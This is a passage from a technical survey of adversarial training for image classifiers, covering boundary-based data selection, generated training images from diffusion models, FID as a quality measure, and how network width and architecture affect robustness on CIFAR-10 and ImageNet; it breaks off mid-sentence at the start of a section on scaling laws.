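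### Choosing images near the decision boundary

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, asked whether a small part of the extra data could do the work of the whole. They looked for images near the boundary between two classes, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the label. Their best selection method works as follows:

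1. Compute each unlabelled image's features in the last hidden layer of the ordinary classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels.
2. Group the features into clusters with k-means, which places each image with the nearest cluster centre.
3. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest. An image at distances 5.0 and 5.2 scores 0.2 and is probably near a boundary, while one at 2 and 9 scores 7.
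4. Keep some of the images with the lowest scores and fill the rest of the quota with a random choice from the others.

The random images keep the network from overfitting to the boundary. For instance, when Ghosh and colleagues kept 20% of a set of generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mixture had 40% boundary images.

They tested the method on the 500,000 Tiny Images pictures for CIFAR-10 and the 531,000 extra images for SVHN. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with budgets of 0.031 and 0.015:

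| Share of the extra images | Selection | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 49.2% | 68.3% |
| 10% | random | 52.4% | 73.0% |
| 10% | k-means | 55.3% | 75.2% |
| 20% | random | 54.2% | 73.2% |
| 20% | k-means | 57.8% | 75.1% |
| all | none | 58.6% | 75.3% |

A tenth of the images was practically as good as the full set on SVHN, and a fifth came within a point of it on CIFAR-10. Selection by k-means also beat a random selection of the same size every time, so the method reduces the amount of data needed. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline without extra data is doubtful. Its clean and PGD accuracies match those that Carmon and colleagues published for the original TRADES network, but the table gives its AutoAttack accuracy as 49.2%, while RobustBench lists 53.08% for that network. Adding unlabelled images therefore probably helps less than the table suggests.

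Ghosh and colleagues report that data selection cut total runtime three- to fourfold, but this figure is for generated images. With Tiny Images, training time fell from 28.5 to 14.8 hours, mostly because they trained for 100 epochs instead of 200. They defined an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of dataset size, so the two networks can be compared fairly at epoch 100. At that point, robust accuracy was 57.6% for the network trained on all 500,000 images and 57.8% for the one trained on the selected fifth. Shorter training alone would therefore have saved about as much time on Tiny Images. With a million generated images, selection improved robust accuracy by 1.3 points at equal training time.

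Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays, with 852 labelled images from COVIDGR and unlabelled images from CoronaHack, which has 5,910. A ResNet-18 reached 56% robust accuracy with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them. The labelled test set has only about 170 images, so the standard error is almost four points. Because the two classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50%. These results are too weak to show that the method works on medical images.

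### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that it contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive images. The creators considered the dataset too large, and its images too small, to screen by hand. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

Both 2019 teams had published their selected images, so anyone who still has those files can repeat the training, though this goes against the creators' request. Ghosh and colleagues still used the 500,000-image subset in 2025. Repeating the selection is harder because it requires the full collection, which no longer has an official source. Without it, other teams can't easily test a different filter, look again for near-duplicates of test images, or find out why one set of 500,000 images helped and the other did harm.

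The SVHN experiments don't have this problem, because their extra images are part of SVHN itself. For CIFAR-10, researchers can replace the collected pictures with generated ones, which have been used to train the record-setting networks since 2023.

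## Images made by generative models

Since the withdrawal of Tiny Images, generated pictures have become the usual source of extra training data for CIFAR-10. A generative model learns from a set of images and produces new ones that resemble them. Most teams train it on the same 50,000 images that the classifier uses, so their results still count as using no outside data. Even so, adding these pictures has raised robust accuracy more than any of the loss functions in the earlier sections.

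### How a generator can help without new data

This seems paradoxical, because all of a generator's information about cats or trucks comes from its training images. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, generated data would be useless. Suppose a learner averages ten labelled examples, uses that average as the centre of a generator, and draws a million examples from it. The average of the million is practically the same as the average of the ten, so the learner ends up with the same weights as before. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) also mentions a widespread belief that generated images are too similar to one another to train a better classifier than the originals do.

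The difference is probably that neural networks use their training images less efficiently than the averaging rule does. In adversarial training, a classifier can lower its loss by memorising the 50,000 images. A generator has to learn how whole images vary, and its samples fill some of the gaps between the training images. The classifier can learn from those samples what it missed in the originals.

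Gowal and colleagues proved that a network of unlimited capacity can become as robust as if it had trained on the true distribution, provided three conditions hold. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels must label every realistic image correctly. The generator must never produce an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one but gets a different label. The generator must also have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. Most generated images can be unrealistic under these conditions, because a large enough network can fit them and still classify realistic images correctly. A smaller network needs generated images that closely match the real distribution.

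To test this with a very crude generator, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million extremely blurry pictures. When these made up 20% of the training images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 54.44% to 55.37%. The evidence is modest, because ten baseline networks had a standard deviation of 0.39 points and 20% was the best of several proportions. But every proportion from 10% to 50% improved robust accuracy.

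### What FID measures

The usual measure of how close generated images are to real ones is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Evaluators run both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and record the features in a late layer. They then compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real features (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

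Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same means and covariances. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and 4 and 1.5 on generated ones, FID is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

A low FID doesn't guarantee that generated images are useful training data. A generator that copied its training images exactly would have an FID of about 0, but the copies would add no new information to the classifier's training set.

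### Augmentation combined with weight averaging

The method of training on generated images came from work on data augmentation, which alters existing images. Rice and colleagues had found that cutout and mixup barely improved on early stopping. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that such methods help when combined with weight averaging.

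Weight averaging works best when the network stays robust throughout training. With ordinary cropping and flipping, robust overfitting also weakens the averaged network. With mixup, the network's robustness peaks lower but doesn't decline, so the averaged network keeps improving and overtakes the baseline. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, worked best.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten WRN-28-10 networks with ordinary augmentation and ten with CutMix. Robust accuracy averaged 54.44% (standard deviation 0.39) with ordinary augmentation and 57.50% (standard deviation 0.24) with CutMix. Few gains in this field have been tested with so many repeated runs. CutMix also added 2.9 points on a WRN-70-16. Mixup added only 0.9 points on the smaller network, and two automatic augmentation schemes designed for ordinary training lowered robust accuracy.

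CutMix helps much less when the training set already includes extra images. With 500,000 images added from Tiny Images, CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised the WRN-70-16's by 0.7 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) later tested CutMix and four other schemes on a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images, and none beat cropping and flipping. Augmentation and extra images therefore seem to make up for the same shortage of data.

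### The first generated training sets

Rebuffi and colleagues generated a million images with DDPM, an early diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier assigned the pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training. Each batch had three real images for every seven generated ones, and an epoch was still 50,000 images. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each real image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times. Without generated images, it would train on each real image 400 times.

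The generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73% for the WRN-28-10 and from 57.14% to 63.58% for a WRN-70-16. Adding CutMix brought the larger network to 64.20% but didn't help the smaller one. Square Attack found no errors on these networks that the gradient-based attacks had missed, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking.

The group later split this work into two papers, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* and the one by Gowal and colleagues, so their matching results do not independently confirm each other. In the second paper, the group also increased the number of generated images to 100 million and trained a WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs, reaching 66.10%.

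Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) provided independent support in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They also used DDPM images, but in equal numbers with real ones, which doubled the training time. Their WRN-34-10 reached 60.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network. The 7.5-point gain shrinks to about 6.7 points against the better-tuned TRADES network from Pang's group. Certified accuracy was also 7.6 points higher than with Carmon and colleagues' method without extra data.

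The generated images were still less useful than real ones. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, 500,000 images from Tiny Images brought the WRN-28-10 to 63.05%, more than two points above the result with twice as many DDPM images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that generated images differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their value for training.

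### Why FID is an unreliable guide to the best generator

Gowal and colleagues compared five generators by adding a million images from each to the training data of a WRN-28-10. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. VDVAE learns to compress images into codes and decode them again. The coverage column gives the share of test images that were the closest match, by Inception features, for at least one generated image.

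| Generator | FID | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.3% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.1% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had the best FID, but training on DDPM's images raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points more than training on StyleGAN2's. Gowal and colleagues found signs that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training set, which FID doesn't penalise.

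Sehwag and colleagues found a larger mismatch when they trained ResNet-18 networks on generated images alone. A million DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% for the 50,000 real training images. StyleGAN had a slightly better FID than DDPM but gave 45.0%. Two versions of BigGAN with FIDs below 5 gave less than 34%, while a generator with a worse FID of 12.96 gave 43.5%.

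They proposed a different measure, ARC, based on a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both. As the allowed perturbations grow, the network's accuracy falls towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and 50%, so a small value means that small perturbations are enough to stop the network from telling the two kinds of image apart. ARC ranked all seven generators in the right order, with 0.06 for DDPM and 0.32 for StyleGAN. This is encouraging, though all seven were CIFAR-10 generators tested with one architecture.

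### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues kept most of the 2021 recipe but replaced DDPM with EDM, a diffusion model from 2022. They used a version that generates images of a requested class, and used that class as the label. For sets of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier was most confident about. For larger sets, they kept every image. Real images made up 30% of each batch when the generated set had one million images, and 20% when it was larger.

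This table shows the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Source | Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | none | WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
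| Wang and colleagues | 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

On the WRN-28-10, one million EDM images gave robust accuracy as high as 100 million DDPM images did, and much higher clean accuracy. The standard deviation across five runs with one million images was only 0.12 points.

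The new generator doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the labels and some training settings also changed. Several comparisons that Wang and colleagues ran with their own recipe help separate these effects. Each row uses a million images and a WRN-28-10. "Steps" are the rounds of noise removal that EDM uses to make an image.

| Generator | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
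| Older diffusion model, original sampling method | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% |
| The same model, EDM's sampling method | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM without requested classes, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| EDM with requested classes, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| EDM with requested classes, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| EDM with requested classes, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
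| EDM with requested classes, 40 steps | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |

Training on older images with an FID of 2.98, close to DDPM's, gave 61.46%. That is 0.7 points above the 2021 result, so training settings probably account for some of the improvement and the better generator for most of the rest. Generating images for specified classes barely changed FID but added 0.9 points, perhaps because the labels were more accurate.

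Within a single generator, images with a very poor FID give worse results. Cutting the number of steps from 20 to 5 lowered the result by 5.6 points, although using these images was still better than using no generated images. Going from 10 to 20 steps added only half a point.

### Image count, training length and early stopping

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of images while training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

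| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Most of the gain came from the first 500,000 images. The paper attributes the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the training run matters too. At this mix, 400 epochs use only 14 million generated images. With 20 million or 50 million available, the network trains on most of them at most once, so the larger set can hardly make a difference.

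Longer training improved robustness, and most of the gain came by epoch 1,600. With 20 million images and larger batches, robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400.

Early stopping made almost no difference in these runs. In the longest one, the best checkpoint came at epoch 2,358, and its robust accuracy was only 0.01 points higher than the final network's. Without generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 86, and accuracy then fell by 9.7 points. Extending training without generated images to 800 epochs gave slightly worse results, even at the best checkpoint, so longer training alone does not explain the gains from generated images.

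### Competing explanations

Less overfitting is the best-supported explanation for the benefit of generated images. In the runs without them, accuracy on attacked training images ended nearly 60 points above accuracy on attacked test images, and this gap shrank as the number of generated images grew. But preventing the late decline can't be the whole benefit, because the decline had almost disappeared with 200,000 images, and going to one million still added another 3.4 points at the best checkpoint.

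Better coverage of the distribution could explain those further gains. Gowal and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbour of each new image among equal numbers of training, test and other new images. For mixup, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time, so mixup adds little that the training set doesn't already contain. For DDPM, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often. Among the five generators they compared, those with better coverage always gave higher robust accuracy. However, DDPM covered less than one percentage point more of the test set than StyleGAN2, which seems too little to explain a 2.6-point gap in robust accuracy. Coverage is also a rough measure, since it depends on which images are close together in Inception's feature space.

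In 2026, Huang and colleagues raised the possibility that generated images help because they are easier to classify, citing earlier work that found this to be true of diffusion images compared with real ones. They argued that image quality, the usual explanation, may not be the most important factor. Their own evidence comes from the number of feature directions described earlier, which fell from 14 to 11 with generated images. The network was then most robust when it used all 11, whereas without generated images it had been most robust when restricted to nine of its 14. One reading is that the network had fewer directions that helped it classify clean images but made it easier to attack. This evidence is indirect, though, because no experiment varied how easy the images were to classify while holding their quality fixed.

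Training on generated images that are easy to classify does not ensure robustness on real images. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on BigGAN images alone, it correctly classified about 95% of new BigGAN images under attack but only 43% of real test images. With DDPM images, the figures were 64% and 58%. The BigGAN images were easier to classify but less useful for training, probably because they were too similar to one another.

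Comparisons between generators better support the doubts about image quality, since a lower FID often failed to give a more robust classifier. Quality seems to matter up to a point, after which variety, correct labels and training time matter more. Label errors do less harm than one might expect, as was also the case with unlabelled photographs. When Gowal and colleagues used a labelling classifier with only 74% accuracy, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15%.

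### Smaller gains on other datasets

The 2021 recipe helped much less on some datasets than on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi et al. and Gowal et al. obtained these results with the standard ℓ∞ perturbation budgets, using one million generated images for the smaller datasets and five million for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
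| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 6.29 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 4.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 31.23% | 2.48 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |

The small gain on CIFAR-100 was partly due to the limits of early generators and labels. An ordinary classifier is right on only about 80% of CIFAR-100 test images, so its pseudo-labels contain many errors. EDM avoids these errors by generating images of a requested class. With 50 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 to 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 30.03% for the best 2020 network of the same size. That 12.6-point difference is almost as large as the corresponding 13.6-point difference on CIFAR-10.

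ImageNet already has over a million training images, so it is less short of data. The ResNet-152 gained 2.3 points after 100 epochs but 0.9 after 200, which suggests that the generated images partly sped up learning. Sehwag and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on a low-resolution version of ImageNet with a budget of 2/255.

More recent results are better. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, four million images from a newer generator raised the robust accuracy of a pretrained ConvNeXt-B by 4.9 points and a pretrained ViT-B/16 by 3.3, even without alignment. Both the generator and the networks had changed since 2021, so it's unclear which mattered more.

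Results on Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, show how much the generator's training data can matter. Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the larger gain therefore depends on the many real photographs outside the classifier's training set, even though the classifier never saw them directly.

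### What the recipe costs

In Wang and colleagues' setup, the number of generated images doesn't change the time an epoch takes, but the best results need many more epochs. Their WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100 graphics processors, so 2,400 epochs take nearly six days. The WRN-70-16 took 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight processors, so 2,000 epochs take almost two weeks. Training that one network uses about 2,600 processor-hours, which helps to explain why few teams repeat the largest runs.

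Generating the images takes less compute. Five million took about 11 hours on four A100s, so 50 million would take about four and a half days and fill about 150 gigabytes uncompressed. Teams can skip this step by downloading images that others have released, as Huang and colleagues did for CIFAR-10, but a new dataset also needs a generator, which takes additional compute to train.

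## Wider networks, other architectures and more compute

Trained with generated images, the best WRN-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was 3.4 points more robust than their best WRN-28-10, but it has more than seven times as many parameters. Researchers have long assumed that resisting attacks takes a larger network than ordinary classification does. The intuitive reason Mądry and colleagues gave is that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes.

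Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and an attacker can change each number by up to 1. Class A has examples at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and class B has one at (5, 1.5). Without an attack, a horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the classes. But the attacker can move each point anywhere within a square two units wide, so a robust boundary must pass above the class A squares, which reach up to 1, and below the class B square, which reaches down to 0.5. No straight line can do this, because a line that is above 1 on both sides is also above 1 in the middle. The classifier must be able to represent a boundary that bends down under the class B square.

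This explains why a very small network might fail, but it doesn't show whether a network with 36 million parameters needs more, or where to add them.

### The dispute over width

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network labels the clean image correctly and no permitted perturbation changes that label. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. Stability does not depend on whether the label is correct, so a network that labeled every image "cat" would be perfectly stable.

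One of their WRN-34-10 networks, trained with TRADES, had 84.9% clean accuracy, 67.3% stability and 54.2% robust accuracy. So about 54 of every 100 predictions were correct and stable, 31 were correct but unstable, 13 were wrong but stable, and 2 were wrong and unstable.

They trained 34-layer WideResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10, three times for each setting. With the same TRADES penalty weight β, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

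| β | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Clean, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% | 84.90% |
| 9 | 48.01% | 55.34% | 55.29% | 84.13% |
| 12 | 47.87% | 55.61% | 55.98% | 83.59% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% | 82.81% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | 56.43% | 82.21% |
| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% | 81.74% |

The best penalty weight β rose from 9 to 12 to 18 as the networks got wider. Doubling the width from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy at the usual β of 6, but improved it by 0.8 points when each width used its best β. The stronger penalty lowered the widest network's clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

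Whether there is any gain at β = 6 depends on the attack. Under FAB, Square Attack and an attack on the logit margin, the width-10 network was 0.5 to 0.9 points ahead at that setting. Raising β to 18 also helped that network less under FAB (1.4 points) than under PGD (2.2 points).

Wide networks can be less stable overall without being easier to fool. At β = 6, the width-10 network kept 63.8% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 62.7% for the width-1 network. The narrow network was more stable overall only because more of its answers were wrong and stayed wrong. PGD probably overstates stability on misclassified images, since it tries to raise the loss for the correct label and can do that without changing a wrong answer. With standard adversarial training, though, the wider network was easier to fool, as the share of correct answers that survived fell from 62.1% at width 1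 to 58.5% at width 10.

Wu, Chen and colleagues explained the effect with the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change near an image. If the constant is K, a perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most εK. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H, they proved an upper bound on K that grows in proportion to √(mH), so a network four times as wide has twice the bound. The proof assumes a very wide network whose weights stay close to their starting values. A larger bound doesn't guarantee a larger constant, but when they estimated the constant during training, it was generally larger in wider networks.

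Tuning β on a wide network takes a lot of computation, so they proposed width adjusted regularisation. The method starts by finding the best β for a thin network and recording the ratio of its clean loss to its robustness penalty at the end of training. While the wide network trains, the method raises β when the ratio is below that target and lowers β when it is above. On a WRN-34-10, β settled at about 16, and PGD accuracy was 56.46%, almost the same as with manual tuning. The whole procedure took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192.

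Under AutoAttack this network scored 54.73%, 1.65 points above the original TRADES network. The lead shrinks to about 0.8 points against the TRADES network that Pang and colleagues retrained with a larger weight decay. With adversarial weight perturbation, raising β from 6 to 12 gained only 0.3 points under PGD, and β = 18 was worse than β = 6. The benefit of a strong penalty may therefore partly overlap with that of other remedies for overfitting. Researchers have not followed the advice to raise β in more recent recipes. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for every network they trained, including the widest.

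### Where extra depth and width help

A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, each a group of similar blocks, and the second and third stages each halve the image's resolution. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether it matters which stage gets extra parameters. The standard WRN-34-10 has five blocks per stage. They used standard adversarial training to train a network for each of the 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage.

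Networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust under 20-step PGD than some with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million, robustness varied by up to six points depending on the arrangement alone. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

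Narrowing the last stage worked even better. With width factors of 10, 10 and 4, a network of 17 million parameters reached 54.99%, compared with about 52% for the standard design. Removing the last stage altogether, however, made the network two points less robust than the standard one. Doubling the width of all three stages of the improved design quadrupled its parameters to 68 million but added only 0.36 points.

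To be fair, they compared this larger version with a WRN-34-12, which has 66 million parameters. These are the AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint.

| Dataset | Training | WRN-34-12 | Narrower last stage | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
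| CIFAR-10 | Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 24.42% | 25.20% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.85% | 25.23% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 26.92% | 28.63% | 1.71 |

All seven comparisons show a gain, which is better evidence than any one of them. However, the first baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues got 52.19% from standard adversarial training on the smaller WRN-34-10 with well-chosen weight decay, two points more than the redesigned network. Huang, Wang and colleagues' own theory suggests that the gains from narrowing layers and from weight decay may overlap. Their bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with the width of each layer and with the spread of its weights, which weight decay reduces.

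Their measurements only partly support this explanation. Narrowing the last stage lowered the measured constant for the whole network and improved robustness. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the constant but didn't improve robustness, so a low constant isn't enough. They presented the redesign as an alternative to the stronger penalty that Wu, Chen and colleagues had recommended. The two papers share an author, Quanquan Gu, so their agreement about the risks of width isn't fully independent.

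*RobArch* (2023) found that a small last stage also helps in networks with four stages, the usual design for ImageNet. The best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks. Combining three width settings that had each worked best on its own made the network less robust, so architectural gains don't simply add up.

### Redesigned convolutional networks

The same 5-8-13-1 arrangement appears in the ImageNet network of Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, who combined several design changes. Their rule for depth and width uses the average ratio of a stage's width Wᵢ, its number of channels, to its depth Dᵢ, its number of blocks. The average leaves out the last stage, so for a network with four stages it is

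$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\frac{W_3}{D_3}\right)$$

In a random sample of networks, the most robust had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, averaged over the first three stages. The standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. The redesigned version is deeper and narrower, with widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13 in those stages, so its ratio is (36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13)/3, or about 9.

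The first layers are also changed to process overlapping patches of the image and reduce its resolution later than usual. Each block gets a squeeze-and-excitation module, which uses a summary of the whole image to strengthen some channels and weaken others, and SiLU replaces ReLU. On ImageNet, with a fast form of adversarial training, these changes and those to depth and width together raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.59% to 39.65%, while the number of parameters rose only from 25.7 to 26.2 million. Depth and width contributed 3.3 points, SiLU 3.2, squeeze-and-excitation 1.5 and the first layers 1.0.

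The gains under AutoAttack varied widely:

| Dataset | Network | Training | Original | Redesigned | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial training | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 |
| ImageNet | WRN-101-2 | Standard adversarial training | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
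| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Two of the larger CIFAR-10 gains shrink against stronger baselines. Gowal and colleagues averaged 50.80% robust accuracy with standard adversarial training on a WRN-28-10, which reduces one gain from 3.5 points to 1.2. Wang, Pang and colleagues got 63.35% from the same architecture with one million generated images, which reduces the other gain to 1.8 points. A real improvement seems to remain in both cases.

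The last row, which set a leaderboard record, is the weakest evidence on CIFAR-10. Both networks have 267 million parameters and were trained for 2,000 epochs on the same 50 million generated images, in batches of 1,024, so the comparison is fair. But a gain of 38 test images between two single runs could easily be chance. Huang, Chen and Lin list both networks under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, where the redesigned one is 1.1 points worse (68.71% against 69.78%).

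The ImageNet gains are much too large to be due to chance. The redesigned WRN-101-2 also has fewer parameters than the original, 104 million against 127 million, so size can't explain its lead. It is harder to say whether the design itself is robust. *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that studies of this kind often rely on adversarial training, which makes it difficult to isolate the architecture's contribution.

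### Vision transformers with two-pixel patches

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch draw on information from all the others. ViT-B/2 divides a CIFAR image into 256 of them. WideResNets had held the CIFAR records for years when Wu, Song and colleagues reported that ViT-B/2 had overtaken the WRN-70-16. They used the same generated images but changed several training settings:

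| | WRN-70-16 | ViT-B/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 50 million | 50 million |
| Epochs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 267 million | 85 million |
| Operations per image | 38.8 billion | 21.9 billion |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Lion |
| TRADES β | 5 | 3 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Network selected | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
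| Clean accuracy | 93.25% | 94.35% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 70.69% | 71.31% |

The transformer trained badly with stochastic gradient descent, reaching only 75% clean accuracy. Using Lion instead probably did not give it an unfair advantage, since Lion hardly changed the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10.

The other settings matter more. With the WideResNet's β and label smoothing, ViT-B/2 scored 71.07% robust and 93.03% clean accuracy, only 0.38 points above the WideResNet in robust accuracy and slightly below it in clean accuracy. Lowering β produced most of the transformer's advantage in clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues also compared settings by their test accuracy, which slightly favours the best one. At equal training length, the two architectures are therefore about equally robust, but the transformer has a third of the parameters and uses little more than half the computation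 per image.

The evidence for transformers is stronger with longer training. A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, improved from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 reached 73.71% after training for about as long, with more parameters and six times as many distinct images. The 1.26-point difference between the two networks would be statistically significant even if they disagreed on 40% of the test images.

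Transformers depend heavily on extra data. After 1,000 epochs without generated images, ViT-B/2 had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of the training data. Training length also matters. Huang, Chen and Lin's ViT-B/2 reached 66.41% under AutoAttack after 500 epochs with 20 million generated images, while a WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% after 2,400 epochs.

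*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports much worse results on CIFAR-10 for ViT-B/16, a transformer with 16-pixel patches. Its performance dropped under every adversarial training method tested, including TRADES. The paper attributes this to underfitting on small datasets and noisy gradients. Patch size may also have contributed, because 16-pixel patches divide a CIFAR image into only four pieces unless it is enlarged first. This result is compatible with those for ViT-B/2, but it shows that switching to a transformer isn't enough to improve robustness.

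### Scaling laws for network size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs to compare the benefits of a larger network and more data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They showed each network almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs between 1.65 (closest to real images) and 35.54.

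They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. In simplified notation, it is

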